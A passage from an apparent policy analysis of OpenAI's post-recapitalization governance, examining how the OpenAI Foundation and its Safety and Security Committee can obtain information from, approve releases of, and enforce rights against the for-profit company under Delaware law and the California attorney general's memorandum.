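Investors would also need Microsoft's support to remove a director. If the March 2026 funding round diluted Microsoft's 27% at the same rate as the Foundation's stake, Microsoft now holds about 23% and the other investors hold about 55%, which is too little to remove a director without Microsoft. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, but a director who annoyed investors with repeated safety inquiries would have some reason to worry about being removed.

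### The dispute over overlap

OpenAI says most Foundation directors serve on both boards "to avoid fragmented governance" and to help the mission and commercial success advance together. Critics have argued since the day of the announcement that this arrangement leaves the Foundation without real control.

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize Not For Private Gain's letters, told Obsolete that the overlap significantly undermines the power to hire and fire. The group argued in its November 2025 statement that this power would be "effectively meaningless" if dual directors were loyal mainly to the company. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the deal gave the SSC a "pretty active role", but that much depended on who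 was on the committee and their ties to OpenAI.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. A month earlier, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had warned that the company would answer to the nonprofit and "almost no one else", while the nonprofit acted as a rubber stamp.

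The critics and OpenAI are partly talking about different effects of having the same people on both boards. The overlap helps the Foundation's directors find things out, but it also tends to make them less willing to act on what they learn.

#### Access to information

Overlap between the boards helps the Foundation get information. If the boards were entirely separate, the Foundation would depend on its observers, the SSC's implied rights and whatever the company agreed to send. Dual directors already know about the company's plans, can inspect almost any of its records, and can probably share what they find with the Foundation. Without them, "fragmented governance" would be a real risk, because a board that knows little about a business can easily make bad decisions about it or ignore it.

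However, the Foundation does not need nine dual directors for this. One has the same inspection right as nine, so each additional dual director brings little new legal access. Two or three would still be sensible, since directors have different expertise and any of them could leave.

#### Willingness to use it

The critics have the better argument here. A dual director who approved a training schedule at a company meeting and then told the SSC it was unsafe would be criticizing their own decision and that of eight colleagues. Most people find that hard even when acting in good faith. Six of the nine directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. A director whose firm buys OpenAI's models, for instance, might benefit from an earlier release. These ties give the six more reason to accept management's account, though they don't prove that any of them would put commercial interests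 first.

Todor Markov, another former employee, told Obsolete that the Foundation directors' duty to the mission partly offsets the problem, because the attorneys general can enforce it. On safety issues, directors have the same duty on both boards, so those who serve on both face no formal conflict. They still face a practical conflict, especially when deciding whether something is a safety issue.

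Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. If the committee's membership has not changed since 2024, every other member at the time was a dual director. His testimony is hard to reconcile with Weissman's claim that the nonprofit never imposes its values, although the public does not know how long the delays were or what caused them.

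The memorandum's only specific remedy for divided loyalties is in paragraph 21, which requires dual directors to take an annual course on their duties to each board, taught by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. A course could help directors state which board they are acting for and notice when a question belongs to the SSC. But it cannot make them independent of decisions they have already made, and it is odd that one of the teachers works for the company the Foundation is supposed to supervise. The memorandum does not require dual directors to step aside when the Foundation reviews their decisions, nor does it require the Foundation to have its own lawyers. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation has them.

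The Foundation could question the company more effectively if fewer of its directors sat on both boards. With three shared directors and eight who served only the Foundation, it would have nearly the same legal access to the company's records, and a majority of its board would not be reviewing decisions they had made as company directors.

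## How an ordinary controlling shareholder gets information, and how the Foundation compares

Most controlling shareholders learn about their companies from directors they have chosen and from contracts that entitle them to regular reports. The Foundation chooses all of the company's directors, but its published rights don't directly entitle it to quarterly accounts or a budget. They do cover AI models and help from engineers, which few shareholders would ask for.

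### Control with less than a quarter of the shares

The Foundation's ordinary shares fall far short of a majority, but it still counts as a controlling shareholder under Delaware law. The Delaware General Assembly defined the term in March 2025 through Senate Bill 21, *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025). The bill rewrote two sections of the corporation law: section 144, on deals between a company and its insiders, and section 220, on inspecting records.

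Under section 144(e)(2) of the Delaware Code, a shareholder is a controller if, together with its affiliates and associates, it meets any one of these tests:

- It controls most of the votes for directors, or for those directors who together can outvote the rest of the board.
- It has the right, "by contract or otherwise", to have people it selects elected to a majority of the board.
- It controls at least a third of the votes and has authority over the company's management, which together give it as much power as a majority shareholder.

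The Foundation's Class N stock lets it appoint every director, so it has the right to fill a majority of the board. It probably also controls most of the votes for directors, since nobody else can elect one.

Its ordinary shares would not make it a controller by themselves. The estimated 22.3% is well below a third, and new investment will probably lower it. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion in December 2026 at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. If that valuation includes the new money and the company issues no other shares, the Foundation's part would become:

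22.3% × ($1,230 billion ÷ $1,250 billion) ≈ 21.9%

The percentage of shares a company owns matters little to whether it has control. Microsoft held slightly more of the ordinary shares than the Foundation at closing, but judging by the public documents it is not a controlling shareholder, because it cannot appoint directors and has less than a third of the votes. The gap between the nonprofit's ownership and its control was even wider before the recapitalization. Not For Private Gain cited 2023 reporting that the nonprofit owned only about 2% of the old for-profit business, which it nevertheless managed.

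The legal definition brings the Foundation duties but no information. It applies only "for purposes of this section", and section 144 is about conflicts of interest. If a controller makes a deal with the company, or gets a benefit that other shareholders do not share, those shareholders may sue over it. The deal is generally safe from such a suit if it meets one of three conditions:

- A fully informed committee of at least two disinterested directors approved it and had the power to reject it.
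- The terms put to shareholders made the deal conditional on the approval of disinterested shareholders, and a majority of the votes they cast were in favor.
- The deal was fair to the company and its shareholders.

A contract that gave the Foundation new information rights could count as such a deal. The company might have trouble forming the committee, because every known company director also sits on the Foundation's board. Section 144 does not treat a director as conflicted merely because an interested shareholder appointed them, but serving on that shareholder's board is a closer tie. The company could still argue that the contract was fair, which should be easy if the contract helped the SSC find dangerous models. But the risk of a lawsuit gives the company's lawyers a defensible reason to resist generous new terms.

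The Foundation also has less control over removing directors than Delaware law would usually give it. When a single class of stock elects directors, section 141(k) lets only that class vote on removing them without cause. The company's certificate lets other shareholders remove some directors too.

### What any shareholder can inspect

Section 220 gives inspection rights to every "stockholder", controlling or not, so the Foundation has the same rights under it as a former employee with one share. It would keep them even if it sold all its ordinary shares, because its Class N shares are also stock.

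Senate Bill 21 narrowed these rights seven months before OpenAI formed the company. Shareholders could previously ask for a company's "books and records", which the statute did not define. *New Day, New Rules* (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026) describes the amendment as designed to curtail broad inspection rights. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the old rules apply only to lawsuits and demands from 17 February 2025 or earlier, so the new rules apply to any demand on the company.

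A shareholder must now make a written demand under oath, in good faith and for a proper purpose, which the Delaware Code defines as one "reasonably related to a stockholder's interest as a stockholder". The demand must describe the purpose and the records "with reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. Besides the stock ledger and the list of shareholders, the shareholder can ask for nine kinds of record:

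- the certificate of incorporation
- the current bylaws
- minutes of shareholder meetings and records of shareholders' written consents, for the past three years
- communications to shareholders generally, for the past three years
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of any action the board or a committee took
- materials the board or a committee received "in connection with actions taken"
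- annual financial statements, for the past three years
- agreements under section 122(18), which lets a company make governance contracts with its shareholders
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers

The three-year limits do not apply to board minutes or board papers, which are the most useful records for a safety inquiry. OpenAI created the company in late October 2025, so the limits on other records will not exclude anything from the company's own files until late October 2028.

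Some items on the list are more useful at OpenAI than elsewhere. The questionnaires, for example, should show how directors described their own commercial ties. Paragraph 15 of the California memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. The Foundation could use the questionnaires to check those decisions, which would be worthwhile because six of the nine shared directors have ties to OpenAI or its market.

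The stock ledger shows who owns the company's shares. The Foundation could use it to see whether a few investors were close to having enough votes to remove a director. The burden of proof also favors the shareholder. A company that refuses access to the ledger must prove that the shareholder's purpose is improper, whereas a shareholder seeking other books and records must prove that the purpose is proper.

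The entry for section 122(18) could matter more to other shareholders than to the Foundation. That section lets a company agree not to take certain actions without someone else's approval. The unpublished SSC approval contract appears to be such an agreement, since it gives a committee of the controlling shareholder a say over safety decisions. If so, any shareholder with a proper purpose, including a former employee, can ask to inspect it. The company could insist on confidentiality. It could also argue that it signed the contract to satisfy two attorneys general and not under section 122(18), but that argument seems weak because a company can do both at once.

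Shareholders can also inspect some records of subsidiaries, which matters because OpenAI has several. They can inspect a subsidiary's books and records if the parent company actually holds them. If it does not, they can still inspect them if the parent could obtain them through its control of the subsidiary, unless the inspection would break an agreement with an outsider or the subsidiary could lawfully refuse its parent. The list of records open to inspection is no longer for subsidiaries than for the parent, so a subsidiary's engineering logs are no easier to inspect than the company's own.

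### A demand for records about a safety incident

Suppose a former employee who owns shares in the company wants to know whether its directors ignored warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. Delaware courts have long accepted investigating suspected mismanagement as a proper purpose if the shareholder has some evidence for the suspicion. OpenAI has acknowledged the break-in, which should help, but the break-in alone does not suggest that directors were at fault.

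A demand for "all records about AI safety" would almost certainly fail for lack of particularity. A better demand would ask for the minutes and papers of board and committee meetings in 2026 that dealt with the security of model testing. The table shows what the shareholder could expect.

| Record | Can the shareholder get it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of a company board meeting that discussed the break-in | Yes | The list includes minutes of every board meeting, though the company may black out unrelated parts |
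| Slides the directors saw before voting for stricter test security | Yes | The directors received them in connection with an action |
| A briefing that led to no decision | Doubtful | The company can argue that the board took no action |
| Minutes of the SSC | No | The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the company's |
| Raw test logs and engineers' messages | Only in exceptional cases | They are not on the list, so the shareholder must meet a much stricter test |
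| Use of the model | No | A model is not a record on the list, and section 220 only allows inspection and copying |

The briefing is the hardest case. The shareholder could argue that the board acted when it considered the warning and chose to continue as before. The company could reply that directors who only listen to a report have not taken an action. If the company is right, shareholders can inspect fewer papers when a board hears about a danger and does nothing than when it responds. The minutes should at least show that the briefing took place.

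The SSC's position has a similar effect, because the committee that reviews safety in the most detail belongs to the Foundation rather than the company. Papers that management sends only to the SSC never become papers of the company's board, so ordinary shareholders cannot inspect them under this part of the list, but the Foundation already has them.

The law gives shareholders two narrow ways to obtain other documents. Under section 220(f), if the company lacks board minutes, records of board actions, shareholder minutes or annual accounts, a court may order it to produce the "functional equivalent". For example, if the directors discussed the break-in at a meeting without minutes, the shareholder might get a director's notes. The subsection does not make clear whether one missing set of minutes is enough when the company keeps minutes of its other meetings. Mayer Brown noted that the amendments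 raised new questions about what some of the statutory language means, and this could easily become one of them.

Section 220(g) covers documents that are not on the list. The shareholder must show a "compelling need" for specific records and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are "necessary and essential" to the purpose. The usual civil standard is lower and requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025) confirmed that this higher standard applies to emails and text messages. Their reading deserves some weight because Zeberkiewicz was involved in drafting the amendments.

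The former employee will probably get a reasonable picture of what the directors knew, but learn little about what the engineers knew. That may be enough to judge the directors, but not to judge whether the model is safe, which requires the test results.

The Foundation would have an easier time proving a proper purpose, because how the directors handled a break-in is relevant to its interest as a shareholder in deciding whether to keep or replace them. It might find section 220(g) harder to use than the former employee would, because the company could argue that a court order is not "necessary and essential" for a shareholder whose own directors can inspect the same logs and whose committee can ask for them. The Foundation would need to show that it had tried those methods and that they had failed.

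Even when a demand succeeds, the company may restrict how the shareholder uses and shares the records. It may also require the shareholder to agree that any later complaint based on the inspection incorporates all the information in the records, so the shareholder cannot quote a damaging sentence and leave out the explanation that follows it. If the company refuses the demand or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can sue in the Court of Chancery.

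### How controllers usually get more

An ordinary controller seldom needs section 220, because the directors it chooses have a much broader right to inspect records. Senate Bill 21 preserved this difference by adding "and other corporate records" to the provision on directors when it limited "books and records" to a short list. Directors can therefore ask for test logs and internal messages without showing a compelling need, and Delaware courts often let them share these records with the shareholder that appointed them.

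#### Contracts with investors

Directors are a good but irregular source of information, so investors usually ask for a contract that requires reports at fixed times. The National Venture Capital Association publishes a model investors' rights agreement, a companion to its letter for investors without a board seat. Its standard terms require the company to send major investors annual accounts, quarterly accounts and a budget for the coming year, each by a deadline the parties set.

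The model agreement also lets major investors visit the company at their own expense, examine its accounts and discuss its finances with its officers. The company can withhold trade secrets and material whose disclosure would put its legal privilege at risk, and the rights normally end when it lists its shares. A controlling shareholder can often negotiate better terms, but these usually cover money and general business performance. An investor in a software company has little reason to ask for an engineer's help at no charge or the use of an unreleased product.

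Compared with such an investor, the Foundation has unusually good access to the company's technology but no published schedule of reports. The SSC's chair receives the papers that the company's board regularly gets, which should include the company's accounts. The Foundation's chief financial officer, Robert Kaiden, needs reliable figures to value a stake that makes up nearly all of the Foundation's wealth, but confidentiality terms may limit who besides the chair can read the papers.

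The Foundation may have a contract like this. According to OpenAI, all equity holders now own the same type of traditional stock, and the investors who put $122 billion into the company in March 2026 very probably asked for regular accounts. If the Foundation signed the same agreement as those investors, it would have similar rights. Otherwise, some minority investors may have a clearer right to see the company's budget than the Foundation, which controls the company.

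#### Reporting within a group

Some controllers also need information for their own accounts. Accounting rules often require a parent to publish consolidated accounts, which report the parent and the companies it controls as one business. The parent therefore needs detailed figures from each company in a common format, and its auditors must be able to check them. When a parent sells part of a subsidiary to the public but keeps control, the two companies commonly sign an agreement that requires the subsidiary to keep supplying these figures.

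The California memorandum contains no such arrangement. The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 does not show whether the Foundation consolidates the company, since a charity's tax return generally covers only the charity itself. If the Foundation does consolidate the company, its finance staff and auditors should receive far more information about the company's revenue, debts and contracts than the published terms suggest. These financial reports would still contain little about safety. They might mention a break-in that caused a large loss or a lawsuit, but not a model that behaved strangely in a test.

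#### A wholly owned subsidiary

A parent that owns all of a company's shares has the best access to its information. In *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary are obliged only to manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. Those directors will rarely have a good reason to refuse the parent a file, because there are no minority shareholders to protect and the parent can replace the whole board. Privacy law or a promise to a customer might still prevent the subsidiary from handing over particular documents.

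Parents of this kind seldom need written information rights, because they can ask the subsidiary's managers, who usually report to the parent's managers, or send in their own staff.

The company differs from a wholly owned subsidiary because outsiders own more than three-quarters of its ordinary shares, and its directors must consider those shareholders' interests on most questions. On safety and security, however, they must consider only the mission, which is also the Foundation's. Their duty there is similar to that of a wholly owned subsidiary's directors, in that the other shareholders' profits do not count. If the SSC asks for the results of a worrying test, the directors cannot properly refuse in order to protect a profitable launch.

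This similarity is limited because the mission-only rule governs how directors decide a question but does not require them to do whatever the Foundation wants. They could sincerely believe that withholding a file would serve the mission, for instance because it described a security flaw that no more people should know about. A sole parent could insist on seeing the file, but the Foundation would have to persuade the directors, rely on its contracts or appoint different directors.

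### The report a public benefit corporation owes its shareholders

The company's shareholders are also entitled to a report that most companies do not have to write. Section 366, part of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires such a corporation to give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. The statement must contain:

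- the objectives the board has set
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress
- objective facts, based on those standards, about the company's success
- an assessment of whether it has met the objectives

If the two years run from the company's formation, the first statement is due by 28 October 2027.

The third item requires the company to provide facts as well as intentions. But the board chooses what to measure. It could adopt standards such as the number of people who use ChatGPT or the number of scientists who receive free access, and report the figures accurately without discussing any safety tests. The duty to consider people whom the company's conduct affects makes it harder to leave safety out entirely, though one general paragraph might be enough.

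Section 366 does not require the company to publish the statement unless its certificate or bylaws do. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the attorneys general had asked for more than Delaware law requires. In paragraph 17 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the company promises fully public reports at least once a year that "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". These reports are more frequent than the statement and reach a wider audience, but paragraph 17 contains nothing equivalent to the four items that section 366 requires. The company could satisfy both rules with one annual document.

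Neither report gives the Foundation an advantage over other readers, because every shareholder gets the statutory statement and anyone can read the public one. A year between reports is also a long time for a committee that may have to decide on a model within weeks.

The Foundation could make the statutory report more useful. Section 366 allows a company's bylaws or certificate of incorporation to require a third-party standard or regular certification by an outside body. The Foundation could ask the directors it has appointed to support a bylaw requiring independent experts to assess the company's safety work every year. This would give the SSC evidence prepared by someone other than management, and a bylaw would be harder to abandon quietly than a voluntary promise.

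### The four positions compared

The table compares the Foundation with an ordinary shareholder, a typical controller that owns only some of the shares, and a parent that owns all of them. The entries for the two kinds of controller describe common practice, which varies by company.

| | Ordinary shareholder | Typical controller | Sole parent | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Finances** | Annual accounts for three years, on demand | Annual and quarterly accounts and a budget, by contract | Whatever it asks for | Annual accounts on demand; others through the SSC chair's papers and shared directors |
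| **Board papers** | Minutes, and papers connected with board actions | Most papers, through its directors | All | Regular papers and all safety papers for the SSC's chair; others through shared directors |
| **Safety evaluations** | What the board saw when it acted; more only in exceptional cases | Through its directors' inspection rights | All | An implied right for the SSC, plus directors' inspection rights |
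| **Model access** | None | None, unless it has a separate agreement | Full | What its mission reasonably requires |
| **Staff access** | None | Meetings with officers | Full, through the subsidiary's managers | Employees' help where its mission reasonably requires it |
| **Cost** | Pays its own costs | Often pays for its own inspections | A matter for the group to arrange | Free for staff, models and other resources |
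| **Who settles disputes** | The Court of Chancery | A court, or an arbitrator if the contract names one | In practice, the parent | The Foundation's board on what resources it needs; unclear for the SSC approval contract |
| **Are the terms public?** | Yes, in the statute | Often not, unless the company is listed | It seldom needs written terms | Partly; the memorandum is public but the contracts are not |

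The Foundation's greatest advantage over a typical controlling shareholder is its use of the company's models and staff. A typical controller would have to pay for such help or negotiate for it each time, and the company could refuse. The Foundation gets it free, and its own board makes the final decision about what it reasonably needs. Normally, only a parent that owns all of a company has comparable power over its resources.

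The SSC can also hold up a release until it gets an answer about a worrying test result, which gives the Foundation an advantage that the table only partly shows. An ordinary controller with the same result can complain to the directors or replace them, but it usually has no direct power over the product.

The clearest gap is in routine reporting. An ordinary investor's contract lists the documents the company must provide and when each is due, but the Foundation's published rights include no such list or dates. If a safety report is late, the SSC may therefore first have to argue that the company owed it one, whereas an investor missing its quarterly accounts can point to the contract. For an overseer with part-time directors and few staff, a fixed schedule of required documents could be more useful than a broad right to request information.

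The Foundation also appears to have no published right to visit the company's offices or data centers, or to question a particular officer. It could probably get both by asking for "operational support" or access to employees, but a typical investor would not have to argue that those terms cover visits and questioning. The difference could matter after a break-in, when investigators may want to see how a test environment worked before anyone changes it.

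The comparison is less certain for safety evaluations. A typical controller and the Foundation both have directors who can inspect the results, but the Foundation should have better access because the SSC can also ask for them. Depending on the terms of the unpublished approval contract, the Foundation's access could be close to a sole parent's or little better than an ordinary controller's.

The Support and Services Agreement could also change the answer either way, for instance by defining "resources" to include or exclude logs and internal reports.

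Paragraph 7 of the California memorandum says the Foundation's approval powers are "further described in definitive documents". The certificate of incorporation is one of these, but since the memorandum uses the plural, they could also include a shareholders' agreement, which is where a controller's right to accounts and budgets would usually be.

A stock market listing would answer many of these questions. In June, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had confidentially submitted a registration statement, the main document for a listing, but had not decided on timing. By December, EconoTimes was reporting that OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. US rules require a company to make its registration statement public at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors, so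 the contracts with the Foundation could become public before those presentations. After listing, the company would have to publish quarterly accounts, which would largely fill the gap in the Foundation's rights to financial information but would not change its access to safety evaluations.

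## Who can enforce the rights, and what the attorneys general can learn

If the company refuses to hand over a safety report, the remedy depends on which document requires the report. California can enforce its memorandum but is not a party to the two unpublished contracts. The Foundation can sue on the contracts, but it would struggle to sue on the memorandum because the Foundation itself made the promises in it.

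### Who promised what to whom

Many paragraphs of the California Attorney General's memorandum describe what the company will do, but the company is not a party and probably could not have been, since OpenAI filed the company's certificate of incorporation the next day. If the company kept board papers from the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, California's claim would be mainly against the Foundation, for failing to make the company comply, even though the Foundation would be the one missing the papers.

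The memorandum treats its commitments partly as promises and partly as statements of fact. They appear under the heading "Representations", but the words "It is therefore agreed" introduce them. In paragraph 22, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on them in agreeing not to object to the recapitalization, on condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. Paragraph 28 reserves all his rights. If OpenAI broke a commitment, he could ask a court to order compliance. If a representation had been false from the start, he could also argue that he was free to object. That argument would be hard to use now, because investors have since put $122 billion into the company and a court would be reluctant to undo the deal.

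Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines, appoints no monitor and gives no deadline for correcting a breach, so the court would have to work out the remedy.

Bonta also has powers that do not come from the memorandum. California's charity supervision law makes him primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and covers nonprofits from other states that operate or hold assets in California. He can investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purpose and require people and organizations to testify under oath and produce documents. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, supervises the Foundation as a Delaware charity.

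Campaigners and other members of the public generally have to persuade one of these officials to act. California's attorney general can let a private person sue over a charity in the state's name, but does not have to.

### What the Foundation can do itself

If the company refuses to provide information, the SSC's quickest response is to withhold approval of a model until the information arrives. The SSC can do this without spending money or going to a judge, but only while the company is waiting for its decision on a model.

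The Foundation's board could also replace the company's directors with people who would order management to cooperate. If that failed or seemed excessive, the Foundation could sue under the SSC approval contract or the Support and Services Agreement. It would ask for specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires, because money would not help the committee judge a model. Delaware's Court of Chancery can hear urgent contract cases within weeks, though the contracts may require the two sides to arbitrate instead or to negotiate first.

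The Foundation is the party to both contracts, so its board would normally decide whether to sue. The SSC might be able to hire lawyers and sue on its own if the September 2024 written consent allows it, but only one passage of that consent is public. Otherwise, Kolter and Paul Christiano would need four of the nine dual directors to vote with them.

Those directors would have reasons to hesitate, because they would be suing a company they help to run, possibly over a refusal they had known about or approved. A public lawsuit could also frighten investors shortly before a stock market listing and reduce the value of the shares that make up nearly all of the Foundation's wealth. A director could sincerely believe that this would harm the mission by leaving less money for grants. Paragraph 8 should rule out that argument in a dispute over safety, at least if the argument is really about protecting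 the share price, but directors seldom have to explain publicly why they did not sue.

The dual directors also need a lawsuit less, because any of them can demand the records as a company director. The lack of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that the Foundation is getting what it asks for. The Foundation's remedies are weakest when most of the dual directors agree with management that the SSC should not see something. In that case, Kolter's best option might be to tell Bonta's office. The memorandum does not forbid this, though a separate confidentiality agreement might restrict what he could hand over.

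### Whether the approval contract is valid

The company could also resist by arguing that the SSC approval contract is invalid. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, a company's board manages its business unless the law or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A contract that lets someone else block the board's decisions could conflict with that rule.

The leading case concerns Moelis & Company, the investment bank that later advised Delaware on the recapitalization. Before it went public in 2014, the bank agreed that its founder, Ken Moelis, had to approve 18 kinds of decision in advance, which together covered most of what a board does. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. In February 2024, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery ruled in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* that these approval rights were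 invalid. He reasoned that the bank could not take so much authority from its board by contract, although it could have put many such limits in its certificate of incorporation.

The decision alarmed companies with similar agreements, and Delaware's legislature responded within months. Section 122(18), in force since 1 August 2024, lets a company make contracts with current or future shareholders that require the approval of "1 or more persons or bodies" before the company acts. The company must receive something in return, but its board decides how much is enough. A term is unenforceable against the company if it contradicts the certificate, or if Delaware law would not allow it even in a certificate.

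The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling in January 2026 because the pension fund had sued too late. It held that the approval rights were at most voidable, meaning valid until someone successfully challenged them, not void from the start. A shareholder could therefore lose the chance to object by waiting, and the fund had waited about nine years. The court did not decide whether the approval rights violated section 141(a).

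The OpenAI contract should not depend on the answer, because the parties agreed to make it more than a year after section 122(18) took effect. The Foundation is a shareholder, the SSC is a "body", and safety approvals are the kind of prior consent the section describes. Because of the certificate's mission-only rule, a court is also unlikely to find that the contract conflicts with the certificate. Section 122(18) leaves the directors' duties in place, so shareholders could still claim that the directors breached them by signing the contract or by how they carried it out. But that claim would be weak on safety matters, where the directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

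A more basic uncertainty is whether the final contract exists. The memorandum says that the company and the Foundation "will enter" into it, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that they did. California's attorney general should know, because OpenAI has to send that office a copy.

### If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock

Some paragraphs of the memorandum apply only while the Foundation holds Class N stock. Others do not have this condition, so as written they would still apply if the Foundation gave up the stock.

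| Right | Does the text require Class N stock? | Likely position without it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing directors (paragraph 2) | Yes | The right ends |
| The six approvals, such as for a sale of the company (paragraph 7) | Yes | The right ends |
| SSC oversight and approval (paragraph 9) | No | The approval contract continues unless it provides otherwise; oversight of "controlled affiliates" may end |
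| The SSC chair's observer seat and board papers (paragraph 10) | No | The right continues |
| Halting a release (paragraph 11) | No | The right continues, but the company could contest its basis |
| Access to models, research and staff (paragraph 13) | No | The right continues until the Foundation agrees in writing to end it |
| Inspection under section 220 | No, but the Foundation must own some stock | The right continues while the Foundation keeps any ordinary shares |

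The surviving rights would be weaker than they seem. At present, company directors who ignored the SSC would risk losing their seats. Without Class N, other shareholders would choose the directors, the Foundation would probably lose its automatic access to what those directors know, and its main remedy would be to sue. The unpublished contracts may also make the rights depend on the Foundation keeping control, a condition that the memorandum omits. Such a condition is plausible because companies often end an investor's approval rights when its stake falls below a certain level.

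Giving up the stock would almost certainly require 21 days' notice to California under paragraph 19. The notice would give Bonta time to react but no veto, so he would need to persuade the Foundation to keep the stock or ask a court to intervene.

### What a public offering would change

Nothing in the memorandum ends the Foundation's rights when the company lists its shares. The risk is that OpenAI weakens them beforehand by rearranging its stock or renegotiating its contracts, since new investors may dislike a charity's committee being able to stop a product launch. The SSC's contractual rights are more vulnerable than the Class N powers because the company and the Foundation can amend a contract by agreement. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm in its annual report that both would survive a listing.

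After a listing, being well informed could also make it harder for the Foundation to sell shares. US law restricts shareholders from trading on important information that the public does not have. The Foundation will probably need to sell shares to pay for large grants, and it might have to delay a sale because the SSC had just learned of a serious safety problem. It could reduce this difficulty by scheduling sales in advance or by keeping the people who manage its shares apart from the SSC, though the second method is awkward when directors sit on both the SSC and the Foundation's board. Without such arrangements, the Foundation's finance staff might prefer the SSC to receive less information, or receive it later.

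Other shareholders would find it easier to sue the company's directors. Delaware law reserves lawsuits over how a public benefit corporation balances profit against its public purpose for shareholders with at least 2% of the shares. At the March 2026 valuation, that is a very large stake:

2% × $852 billion ≈ $17 billion

Once a company is listed, shareholders with $2 million in shares can sue if that is less than 2% of the company. It is unclear whether the threshold applies to a claim that OpenAI's directors broke the mission-only rule, because that rule forbids them to balance interests on safety issues. Either way, these shareholders would be enforcing the directors' duties, not the Foundation's right to information, though documents from such a lawsuit could help the SSC.

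Some campaigners want California to act before a listing. The Economic Security Project published a coalition's call for Bonta to revisit the memorandum and evaluate whether the Foundation's governance provides independent oversight. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California, a coalition member, warned that the agreement would be "a potential liability" for investors until Bonta intervened. *OpenAI Report Card* quotes a May 2026 letter to Bonta that argued the board structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight".

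Bonta cannot rewrite the memorandum alone. It is an agreement between two parties and ends only if both consent. But he has some bargaining power, because OpenAI would probably rather accept extra commitments than describe an open dispute with its charity regulator in its listing documents.

### What the attorneys general receive

California has several channels of its own for learning about OpenAI. They overlap with the Foundation's, but in places their wording is more generous.

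| Channel | What California receives | When | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings with the company (paragraph 18) | Discussions with senior staff | Quarterly, and more often as needed | The paragraph lists no safety topics |
| Meetings with the Foundation (paragraph 18) | Discussions with members of its Mission & Strategy Committee | Twice a year | The paragraph does not mention the SSC |
| Notice of structural changes (paragraphs 19 and 20) | All material facts about the proposal | At least 21 days before the Foundation consents | No training run or release triggers it |
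| SSC approval contract (paragraph 9) | A copy, and any material amendments | Promptly | The contract may be vague |
| Changes to the SSC's authority (paragraph 11) | Notice of material changes | In advance | There is no minimum period |

Paragraph 18 requires OpenAI to work with Bonta's office on an agenda before these meetings, and to provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". "Operations" is broad enough to cover how the company tests and contains its models. No published term gives the Foundation such an explicit right to information about the company's operations in general. But the meetings happen only if the attorney general's office chooses to hold them, and its lawyers need to know enough about AI to ask good questions.

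The paragraph oddly provides for meetings with the Mission & Strategy Committee but not the SSC, whose members should know best whether the company is giving them what they need. Bonta could still ask to meet Kolter, and the Foundation would find it hard to justify refusing. Without such a meeting, Bonta may hear about safety mainly from the company's managers, whom he can meet twice as often as the Foundation's directors.

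The notice rules in paragraphs 19 and 20 are the strictest. They cover changes to control, the company's mission and Class N rights, as well as moving either headquarters out of California. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so it does not start the 21-day period. Bonta can hire outside experts to review the proposal and charge the reasonable cost to the Foundation. The memorandum provides no similar funding for reviewing a dangerous model, which would be at least as difficult technically.

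The notice rules on the SSC leave a small gap. OpenAI must give advance notice of a material change to the committee's authority, but it only has to send a material amendment to the approval contract promptly after signing it. An amendment that weakened the approval right should count as both, so California could insist on advance notice. OpenAI might reply that the committee's authority comes from the Foundation's board and had not changed.

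Delaware has similar channels. Not For Private Gain identifies paragraph 16 of the Delaware statement as the counterpart to the meetings provision, and paragraph 17 as the counterpart to the notice of structural changes, though paragraph 17 does not include moving the headquarters. Not For Private Gain found no public information on how often officials from either state had met with OpenAI or what they had discussed.

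Employees can also inform California directly. The state's AI transparency law, Senate Bill 53, protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general. It also protects reports to federal authorities and to some people inside the company, but it does not mention directors of a nonprofit that controls the developer. An engineer worried about retaliation might therefore feel safer writing to Bonta than to the SSC.

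### The annual public report

Counting from the recapitalization, the first of the company's annual public reports under paragraph 17 was due around 28 October 2026.

The report does not appear to have come out by early December. Not For Private Gain found none in September, and on 10 November none appeared among the latest items in OpenAI's *Recent news* or on its policy news page, *Global Affairs*. There is therefore no official annual account of what the SSC did in its first year under the new structure.

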